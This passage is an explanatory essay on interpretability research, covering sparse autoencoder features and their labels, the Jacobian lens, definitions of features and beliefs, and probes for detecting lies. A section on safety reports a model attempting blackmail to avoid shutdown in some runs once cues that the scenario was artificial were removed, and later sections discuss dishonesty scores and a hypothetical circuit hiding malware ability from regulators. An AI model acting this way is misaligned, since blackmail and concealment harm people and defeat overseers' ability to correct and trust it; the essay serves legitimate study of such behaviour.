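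The two-unit layer from the discussion of superposition shows what the penalty does. In that layer, "dog" was (1, 0), "cat" was (0, 1) and "car" was (0.6, 0.8), so the pattern (0.6, 0.8) can be described perfectly as either one car or 0.6 of a dog plus 0.8 of a cat. The numbers in *f* add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.1 and 0.14, so training favours the car. An encoder would produce this description if its car entry had weights 3 and 4 and a bias of −4. A car then gives 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1, while a dog or a cat alone gives zero after the ReLU. But the autoencoder would also describe the pattern as a car if the picture actually contained a faint dog and a clearer cat.

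Researchers who look for sparse features therefore assume that the network uses only a few of its features at a time. They adopted sparsity on the hypothesis, as Joshi and colleagues put it, that sparse descriptions are interpretable to people, so human concepts influence the result before anyone labels a feature.

### Writing and scoring the labels

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines public autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They have about 32,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers, or about a million in total. That is too many to study by hand, so a language model labels them. It receives passages that activate an entry and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how strongly the entry will activate on other passages. The score is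 the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The labelling model always writes an English phrase, even if the entry has no content that English can express. The score measures how well a reader of English could predict the entry's activity from that phrase. An entry with strange but real content will get a low score, and so will an entry with no content.

A label can also be wrong despite a high score. Suppose an entry responds to any word that begins with "coff" but is labeled "coffee". In a sample of 10,000 words, "coffee" appears 100 times and "coffin" twice. The entry is active for 102 words and the label correctly predicts 100 of them, so the correlation is about 0.99. The two occurrences of "coffin" show that the label is wrong, but they barely lower the score.

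The score also does not measure what an entry does. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful label shows only that the description predicts when the entry activates, and does not establish the entry's causal role. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that the strength of an entry's activation was a fairly poor guide to the effect of switching it off. An estimate based on the entry's direction was much better.

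### The coffee entry that responds to coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 that OpenAI's o4-mini labelled "references to coffee". The feature responds to "coff", one of the tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model reads, so it is also active for "coffin". Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with a coffin. When the feature was suppressed, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, responds to "morsel" and "morals".

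The researchers conclude that such entries undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. They are right that the feature does not match the concept on its label, but people can easily understand "words containing *coff*". The label is wrong, and the entry is no evidence that the model has features people cannot understand.

Other errors are harder to fix by rewording the label. One entry in layer 18 is labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It responds after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" alone. Smolensky's imaginary network showed similar context dependence, since it represented coffee differently in a cup. An entry in layer 15 is supposed to represent climate change but is active on almost 97 per cent of all tokens. Several others respond far more strongly to the marker at the beginning of every text than to any word.

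Many labels matched how their entries behaved. An entry for "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. An entry for regret and mourning, and one for phrases such as "would have", also matched their labels. But the labels did not reliably distinguish similar entries. Five entries in layer 18 have labels about coffee, and for each the researchers chose ten words or phrases that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" for an entry about café culture. If the labels were right, each list should have activated its own entry more strongly than the other four entries. Only two of the five lists did.

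The researchers also steered the model while it wrote by applying a coefficient to one entry. A positive coefficient strengthens the entry, a negative one suppresses it, and zero changes nothing.

| Label of the entry | Beginning of the text | Coefficient | How the model continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | a margarita |
| | | 2 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | coffee |
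| | | 6 or 8 | hot tea, then coffee |
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | baseball |
| | | 1 | soccer |
| | | 2 | tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | a hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 or 10 | an American robin |

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the text chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The odd results, such as soccer, may mean that the label is too narrow, or that a weak push towards tennis also raises the probability of other sports. Since the researchers fixed the random seed, the change from baseball to soccer could also be an accident of sampling.

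The researchers chose these cases by hand, so nobody can calculate from them what share of labels is accurate. They say the field's better-known demonstrations also leave the proportion of failures unclear, because these present the most successful entries.

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Even with perfect labels, the share of dictionary entries with a human meaning would depend on the dictionary's size. Suppose a network sorts 20 images into red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One of its layers has two units. The first is near 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is near 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs, so a typical red cube produces (1, 1).

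The obvious description uses two properties, colour and shape. An autoencoder's numbers can't be negative, so it would need four entries to represent these properties: red, blue, cube and egg. A red cube activates two of the entries at 1 each, for a total of 2.

A second description uses the four object types. The entry for red cubes points halfway between the axes. A red cube activates only this entry, at √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty is lower, so training favours object types over colours and shapes.

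The third description has one entry for each image. Suppose one red cube is slightly furry and produces (1.1, 0.9). The entry for red cubes rebuilds this as (1, 1), with a squared error of 0.02, while an entry for this image alone would rebuild it exactly. An autoencoder with enough entries could therefore reduce its loss by memorising all 20 images.

The activations are the same in all three cases. But colours and shapes have everyday names, while an entry for the furry cube has no better label than "image 7". A researcher could report that nearly all of the network's features are familiar, or that hardly any are, by choosing the size of the dictionary.

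If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, the two-property description has an advantage because, unlike a list of 20 remembered images, it predicts how the network will treat new images. This is partly why Shea required vehicles to explain success on new samples. Someone who only wants to check that the network behaves well on each type of object might still prefer the four types.

An entry in one dictionary can become several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In one small language model, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three entries in a larger dictionary, one of them just for the digits. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco entry in a dictionary of one million became two entries in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million.

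### Do dictionaries find the network's own units?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry can be broken down into simpler ones). They looked for such a set mainly in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using eight autoencoders for the same layer, each with between 768 and 98,304 entries.

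To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An added entry that reduced the error held information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that increased the error repeated information already there. They could not try every combination, so they used the angle between directions as a shortcut. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Each of the next three increases in size also introduced entries with no counterpart.

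Leask and colleagues tested whether entries can be split into simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The entries it used for rugby included sports, leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R.

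These parts resemble Smolensky's microfeatures, and most of them also have names. Bereska and Gavves count only fundamental units as features, so under their definition "Einstein" would not be a feature, but "begins with a capital E" might be. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. It also decomposed the directions, not the model's computation, so it can't show that later layers use "German" and "scientist" separately when the model reads about Einstein.

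For each of 1,000 randomly sampled entries, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the entry's parts and asked which of five entries they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence than a few chosen examples, but it measures whether the labels fit together, not whether they are accurate. The four wrong answers were random entries, so even a vague label such as "science" would often have been enough to identify the right one. GPT-4o-mini had also written the labels itself.

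Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the learned features are unique by comparing sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. This is a more serious problem than Shea's complaint that single units in different networks rarely share contents, because here the language model is the same and only the tool for reading it has changed.

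An entry that appears with only one seed may still be real. If a layer has more features than the dictionary has entries, two autoencoders could each find different ones. Or they may have divided the same information differently, as when one person sorts the eggs and cubes by colour and another sorts them by type. One could tell these cases apart by adding the entry to the other dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did with dictionaries of different sizes. The entry adds new information if it reduces the error there, and repeats information the dictionary already had if it increases the error.

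Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as Anthropic's.

### What the dictionaries leave out

No autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations perfectly. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. In the table, 100 per cent means the model predicts text as well as it does with the real activations, and 0 per cent means it predicts as badly as it does with all the activations set to zero.

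| Entries in the dictionary (GPT-2 Small) | Average squared error | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many entries as the smallest and less than half the error, but the last doubling in size reduced the error by only 6 per cent. The activity that the dictionary misses does affect the output. The remaining 2 per cent of prediction is a larger loss than it sounds, because it is measured against the enormous damage done by setting a whole layer to zero.

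Some of this activity must be features that a larger dictionary would find, like the one for "make sure". Anthropic thought that even its dictionary of 34 million entries was orders of magnitude too small to be complete. Some of the error comes from the penalty, which makes the autoencoder understate features it has correctly identified. With λ = 0.1, for example, the loss for a car at full strength is (1 − *f*)² + 0.1*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 0.95 rather than 1. Some of the missing activity may not be a sum of a few directions. We can't tell from the size of the error how much of it belongs to each kind.

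Entries without a sensible label can also affect the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports many entries in Llama 3.1 for which it found no meaningful interpretation. It distinguishes these from "dead" entries, which never activate or do nothing when strengthened. The uninterpreted entries changed the text, but not in the way their labels suggested.

### Representations that a model can put into words

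Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoided automatic labels by starting from the model's output. For every token in a Claude model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in a given layer that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the work to a wider audience in July.

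Suppose a layer has two units. If raising the first by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01, then the direction for "spider" is (2, −1). In a real model these effects vary from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged them over a thousand texts, over all positions *t*, and over the same or later positions *t*′ at which the effect might appear:

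*J* = average of ∂*h*final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*).

Here *h* is the activation pattern in the chosen layer and *h*final is the pattern in the last layer. The matrix *J* contains the average effect of every unit in the chosen layer on every unit in the last. Multiplying it by the model's output weights gives one direction per token. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output "spider" from the particular ways one text might lead to the word. Mathematicians call a matrix of such effects a Jacobian, hence the method's name, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation pattern into a ranked list of tokens.

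There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of token directions could match almost any pattern, and in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted only what they could rebuild from a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of patterns that can be built this way the J-space. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method favors using few directions, but the model's vocabulary fixes its dictionary in advance.

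The J-space accounted for only a small part of the activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, never more than 10 per cent of the variation in its activations. It carried readable content only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from the last layers just showed the next token.

### What the small part does

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one for another and let the model continue. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70 per cent of 50 prompts.

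A single swap can also affect many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them with directions other than those for number words.

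The most informative experiments compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept by averaging the activations from prompts about it, without using the lens. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation for concepts the model had to name, and 10 to 15 per cent for unspoken steps in its reasoning.

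When the model had to name an item it had thought of, swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among its top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. When the task required reasoning with an unspoken step, swapping the part inside the J-space put the new answer first in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the J-space fixed, so the remainder had worked mostly by changing the J-space later on.

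The researchers also removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on questions that required an unwritten intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it could still identify whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions.

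Some of the contents matter for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting the situation was artificial.

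In another experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it to ask for them. The trained model reported its work more honestly even when nobody asked for a reflection, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the original model.

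Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, use the more neutral phrase "reportable subframe". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the content of its features does not depend on the answer.

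### What the model uses but does not put into words

Much of the activity outside the J-space is useful. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence, so it must also have represented the language outside the J-space.

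A test of line length gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and altering them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same alteration did not affect where the model broke lines.

A model can thus use a feature that it is not ready to name. Such features can still be easy for people to understand, such as "the text is in Spanish" or "this line has 46 characters". Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's entries lay mainly inside the J-space. The entries outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, and a linguist or programmer could describe many of them.

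The 10 per cent is a share of variation, not of features, and a few strong features can account for more variation than thousands of weak ones. The lens also misses content that has no single-token name, and the researchers believe it captures the readable part only approximately. The figure therefore doesn't show that more than 90 per cent of what the model represents is unintelligible to people.

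The lens can't reveal many unfamiliar contents either, because everything it finds comes with a token attached, though the token is not always the content itself. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, its J-space contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", which together suggest something like "the sea and what lives there". When researchers told the model not to think about a bridge while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared. They tentatively read this as a reaction to failing at the task, but say the instruction alone might have caused it. A list of tokens also doesn't explain a computation. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, but not how the model added 4 and 17.

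### Microfeatures or products of the method?

An entry that nobody can label may be a real microfeature, or the autoencoder may have created it. Autoencoders can easily create such entries, as with the entry for image 7. The autoencoder may also have created entries that change with the random seed, or that combine two independent properties only because it is penalized less for one active entry than for two.

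But an entry can also look meaningless because the labelling model had too little to go on. Suppose an entry responds when a line is about 40 characters long. A labelling model that saw only short excerpts would find unrelated words, and its label would score badly. Yet the swaps with line lengths suggest that Sonnet 4.5 keeps track of line length without naming it. A person would have to think of counting characters to recognise what the entry responds to.

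An unlabelled entry is more likely to be a real feature if it recurs with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and if later layers use it in a way that helps the model with ordinary text. None of these studies applied both tests to a random sample of unlabelled entries. Even entries that passed both might become understandable with more study, as the high-low frequency detectors did. A language model's failure to label an entry from a few passages is weak evidence that people could never understand it.

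## What each definition gives up

The language model may use a sparse autoencoder entry that nobody can label. If it does, the entry is a feature under the permissive definition, but not under the human-concept definition until somebody works out what it responds to. The table applies both definitions to the seven networks, assuming that the human-concept definition also requires the network to encode the property.

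| Network | Human-concept definition | Permissive definition |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensky's imaginary coffee network | All the microfeatures count, because each is an English phrase with a unit of its own | None counts yet, because the network has no later units to use them |
| Network A (sentences about animals) | "Fish or not" counts if the network encodes it | "Fish or not" counts if the network uses it, and so would a stranger distinction |
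| NETtalk | "Vowel" counts, but a single unit's odd mixture of sounds doesn't unless people can make sense of it | Both count if the output units rely on them |
| Image classifiers | A faint pattern counts only if people can understand it | A faint pattern counts if the classifier represents and uses it |
| Modular addition networks | The waves count, because people who know trigonometry can understand them | The waves count, because the network fails without them |
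| AlphaZero | A concept counts if people can learn it, which depends on who tries and for how long | A concept counts if AlphaZero uses it, whoever can learn it |
| Language models | An autoencoder entry counts if it matches something people understand | An entry counts if the model uses it, with or without a label |

The permissive definition is the stricter one for the coffee network, because it requires that the network use a feature as well as that the feature have a meaning.

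### The costs of requiring human concepts

An explanation that leaves out whatever people don't understand can be wrong as well as incomplete. The invented classifier adds a score for ear shape to a score for a faint checkerboard. People who hadn't discovered the checkerboard would explain the classifier's answers by ear shape alone. They would predict that it still answers "dog" after an attacker reverses the checkerboard, but it would answer "cat".

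Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring how much of a network's behaviour their features explain, for example by running a language model on an autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. But under this definition the unexplained part contains no features, so it is easy to dismiss as noise.

Searching a network for human concepts also can't show how many other features it has. Someone who tests for 100 familiar concepts and finds 90 doesn't know whether the network has 100 features or 100,000. Chalmers (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers have to train a separate standard probe for each content.

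The definition also has to specify who must understand the feature. Chalmers distinguishes explanations for the people a system affects, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, from explanations for researchers, which can be highly technical. A feature described as a wave with a frequency of 5 might make sense to a researcher but mean nothing to the patient. Two groups could therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still report different numbers of features because they had different audiences in mind. The same difficulty arises even among chess players, who may differ in which of AlphaZero's concepts they can be taught.

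### An explanation has to explain something to someone

Defenders of the human-concept definition can reply that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tie explanation to understanding. They think a good explanation compresses what it explains, as one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. But compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

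They also identify an assumption behind all of mechanistic interpretability, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism: people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to new inputs. They argue that the field is intractable if this assumption is false.

This is a good reason to want understandable features, but it doesn't show that all features are understandable. A research project may depend on an assumption that turns out to be false. It could also hold for most of a network and fail for the rest, in which case researchers would still learn a lot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and say that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people.

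The defence is stronger if it requires explanations, rather than features, to be understandable. A doctor can insist that a diagnosis be put in words the patient understands without denying that the body contains enzymes the patient has never heard of. Likewise, researchers can require an explanation of a network to be understandable and admit that it leaves some features out.

### The costs of allowing whatever the network uses

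The permissive definition may admit almost anything, because carrying information is very common. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing the world only means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing it. As Shea noted, even an untrained network would meet this definition.

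Requiring that the network use a feature excludes a lot of this information, but not all the odd functions that worried Elhage and colleagues. If a later unit adds the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector, each with a weight of 1, and the network's output depends on that unit, then the network uses "cat plus car". The network could be described as having two features and adding them, or as having a third feature.

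It is also harder to test whether a direction represents something unfamiliar. A researcher who thinks a direction represents "vowel" can collect vowels and consonants and check whether the direction distinguishes them. If she thinks it represents something nobody has a word for, she may not know which examples to collect.

The definition also weakens the connection with folk psychology. Ann's belief that it will rain makes sense of her taking an umbrella. The brightness of a checkerboard can cause a classifier to answer "dog", but it doesn't make sense of the answer unless we also know that dogs and checkerboards tend to appear together in the photographs. We could use a long list of such causes to predict a system's behaviour without knowing what it believes or wants.

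### Three tests that do not ask what people recognise

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding offers a partial answer to the first two problems. She proposes three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She shows how to test each criterion, but doesn't present the three as a complete theory of representation.

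**Information.** Researchers train a probe to predict the property and check it on new inputs. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half the words are nouns and half are verbs, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the error is 0.2 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech.

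To test whether a model uses a property, researchers alter the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same predictions. If the model uses the property, its output should get worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the alteration makes both equally likely, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the alteration produces 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", the output may be worse for the task, but the model still favours a singular verb.

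**Misrepresentation.** Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test the explanation, researchers would alter the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without disturbing other properties. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more confident that the sentence is grammatical.

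These tests require some way of telling which inputs have the property, but the property need not be familiar. The checkerboard would qualify, because a computer can measure it in the pixels. Suppose a striped blanket causes the units that detect the pattern to register −2 for a photograph whose pixels give 1. With an ear value of 1, the classifier's total is −1 and it outputs "cat". Correcting the internal checkerboard value to 1 gives a total of 2 and the output "dog", so the network had misrepresented the checkerboard.

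By contrast, if researchers can say only that a direction represents "whatever makes it active", then by definition it can never misrepresent anything, and nobody can test the claim. The permissive definition can therefore allow unfamiliar content and still be testable, but only where researchers can identify that content independently of the network's response.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's account ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also holds that misrepresentation doesn't need to be on the list. The first objection is partly convincing, since researchers usually want to know what a language model represents across many tasks. But dropping misrepresentation would be a mistake for unfamiliar contents, because the possibility of error stops a researcher from defining the content to fit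 whatever the vehicle does.

Leaving other properties unchanged is difficult in practice, because nobody can train a probe for every property, and Harding expects some of the relevant ones to be "quite 'alien'". If an alteration meant to remove grammatical number also disturbs an unknown property, the output may get worse because of that disturbance rather than the loss of number. So researchers who care only about familiar concepts still need to know about unfamiliar features. Two properties may also be so closely correlated in the training data that no alteration can separate them. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which one the network represents.

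### From active features to beliefs

Even a complete list of familiar features wouldn't show what a system believes. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude matters too, since it might believe that a war has begun or have a war as its goal.

He therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which would identify a system's propositions and its attitudes towards them. His long-term aim is a thought log, which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

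Some researchers have begun to find propositions in neural networks. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations that a particular square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network's moves suited a white tile better.

Language models also have to keep track of which concepts go together. A story in which Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France contains the same names and countries as one in which Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy. Feng and colleagues found that the vectors for a name and its country share values in a particular part of activation space. They trained another probe that uses this link to recover "Greg lives in Italy" instead of just "Greg" and "Italy". The method works only for kinds of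 proposition that the researchers choose in advance.

The parts of a proposition don't have to be familiar. A model could represent that coffee is hot using directions that nobody can name, as Smolensky thought people do. Chalmers even allows for propositions that no human language can express, which researchers might have to record in a new notation. He also accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude terms and expects researchers to replace them with more precise ones. His position is close to weak eliminativism, but it keeps the idea that a system has attitudes towards contents.

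Strong eliminativism is a separate matter, because the 1990 argument was about how a network stores propositions. Meng and colleagues have since tried to change one stored fact in a language model. They found a middle layer that was important for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and retrained it until the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see it to fly to Rome. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

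### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would make a model's internal state count as a belief. They look for states that mark a statement as true or false and that the model then uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The marks should mostly be right for facts the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success.
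- **Coherence.** The marks should fit together. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gave "even" a probability of 0.9 and "odd" a probability of 0.8 would be incoherent, because the two should add up to 1.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the marks should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use.** The marks should guide what the model writes. If researchers alter the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model might recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

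A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to find. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes did well on the original data. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

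Coherence has a similar weakness, because popular opinion in the West is also fairly coherent and a probe could pass by tracking it. There is some evidence against uniformity too, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated.

These criteria apply to the truth mark and what it does, not to the features the model uses to work out the answer. Unfamiliar features would rule out beliefs only if they kept the model from tracking the truth in a coherent and usable way. The failed probes are a bigger problem for the claim that today's models have beliefs than unfamiliar features are.

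Herrmann and Levinstein also require a belief-like state to be useful to the people studying the model. If people couldn't easily interpret or measure a state, Herrmann and Levinstein would not count it as a belief, even if it played that role inside the model. This requirement makes sense for a method of measuring beliefs, but as an account of what the model believes, it has the same drawback as the human-concept definition. A state that guided everything the model wrote could fail to be a belief because the available tools were too crude to read it. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that what counts as uniform will change as the tools improve.

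### Behaviour without a feature behind it

A model may not have a feature for everything important that it does, so listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones, as some researchers hope to do, may not be enough to make it safe. A chess program that looks up an explicit rule about how knights move still needs a way of applying the rule. If it looks that up too, it needs a way of applying the second rule. At some point it must apply a rule without looking up how. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this kind of knowledge as tacit.

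The simplified network with two hidden units, which could classify every sentence about dogs, cats and fish, accepts "Dogs have fur" although none of its parts represents that sentence. Similarly, a chess program that searches hundreds of positions may choose a move because it led to better results on average. The program must store some number that records which move scored best, but it need not represent the reason anywhere. Animals also behave in ways that tend to increase the number of their descendants, though most of them surely don't represent that goal.

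A model could likewise pursue a goal that no list of features contains, even under the permissive definition. The examples show that this is possible, but they don't show that language models do it. Researchers have found directions for many things in language models, and altering those directions often has the expected effect. But this can't show that every goal has a direction.

Whether a tacit state counts as a belief depends on the definition of belief. If a believer is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it, the model may have beliefs that no probe will find. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. They look for one because researchers have much less behavioural evidence from language models than from people, but can inspect every number inside the models.

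### What a lie detector would have to read

These questions matter in practice because researchers want to detect lies from a model's internal states. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard view, a lie is a statement the speaker does not believe, and deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. A model that writes a falsehood might be lying, but it might also be mistaken, writing fiction or playing a role. The words can be identical in all four cases, so researchers have to find out what the model believes and is trying to do.

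Suppose a lie detector tracks popular opinion instead of truth. Many people think that goldfish forget everything within seconds. If a model represented this claim as false but told a user it was true, the detector would report no lie, because the statement matches popular opinion. If the model honestly said that goldfish remember things for months, the detector might report a lie. Training would not reveal this fault if truth and popular opinion agreed on every training statement.

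A detector has other problems if the relevant states are unfamiliar or tacit. Researchers train probes with sentences, so they would struggle to test a belief that no sentence expresses. If the model has no internal mark for truth, the detector may have nothing to compare with the output.

Researchers could define a model as deceptive whenever its answers regularly mislead people, without referring to the model's beliefs. But they could then detect deception from the answers and their effect on users, and would have little reason to look inside the model.

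Developers who find a feature for concealment also need to know what the model is withholding, from whom and to what end. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. The first hides from regulators that the model can write malware, the second protects the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A detector that responded only to "withholding information" would flag all three, but developers would want to remove the first and keep the others.

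### Different decompositions for different purposes

Williams and colleagues draw on biology to support their doubts about a single true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without deciding that only one level is real. They treat a neuron's firing as a single event for some purposes and as the opening and closing of many membrane channels for others. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, a small autoencoder dictionary and a large one could both be right for different purposes.

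The philosopher Fintan Mallory supports a related pluralism in *Formats of representation in large language models*. He argues that a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, much as a language contains both words and sentences. If so, researchers need not choose between clusters and directions for the whole network.

Unlike the pluralists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider another explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer. This test is useful because it can distinguish procedures that give the same answers by different steps. But it doesn't always select one set of features. In the invented network that sorted eggs and cubes, "red" plus "cube" and the single entry "red cube" both rebuilt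 the activations of a typical red cube exactly.

Pluralism is plausible in that case because the two descriptions are compatible, but it is less plausible when descriptions make different predictions. If one autoencoder's description implies that removing a direction will stop a model from writing about Germany and another's implies that it won't, researchers can remove the direction and check, and at least one description will be wrong.

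Pluralism also helps less when the purpose is to find something nobody expected. An engineer who wants to stop a model from writing malware knows roughly what to look for and can choose a decomposition that separates it out, but one who wants to know whether the model has any dangerous aims at all can't choose that way. Pluralism doesn't decide between the two definitions of a feature either, because it makes the answer depend on the purpose. An unintelligible direction may be good enough for controlling a model but useless for explaining a decision to a patient.

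### Separate words for features and concepts

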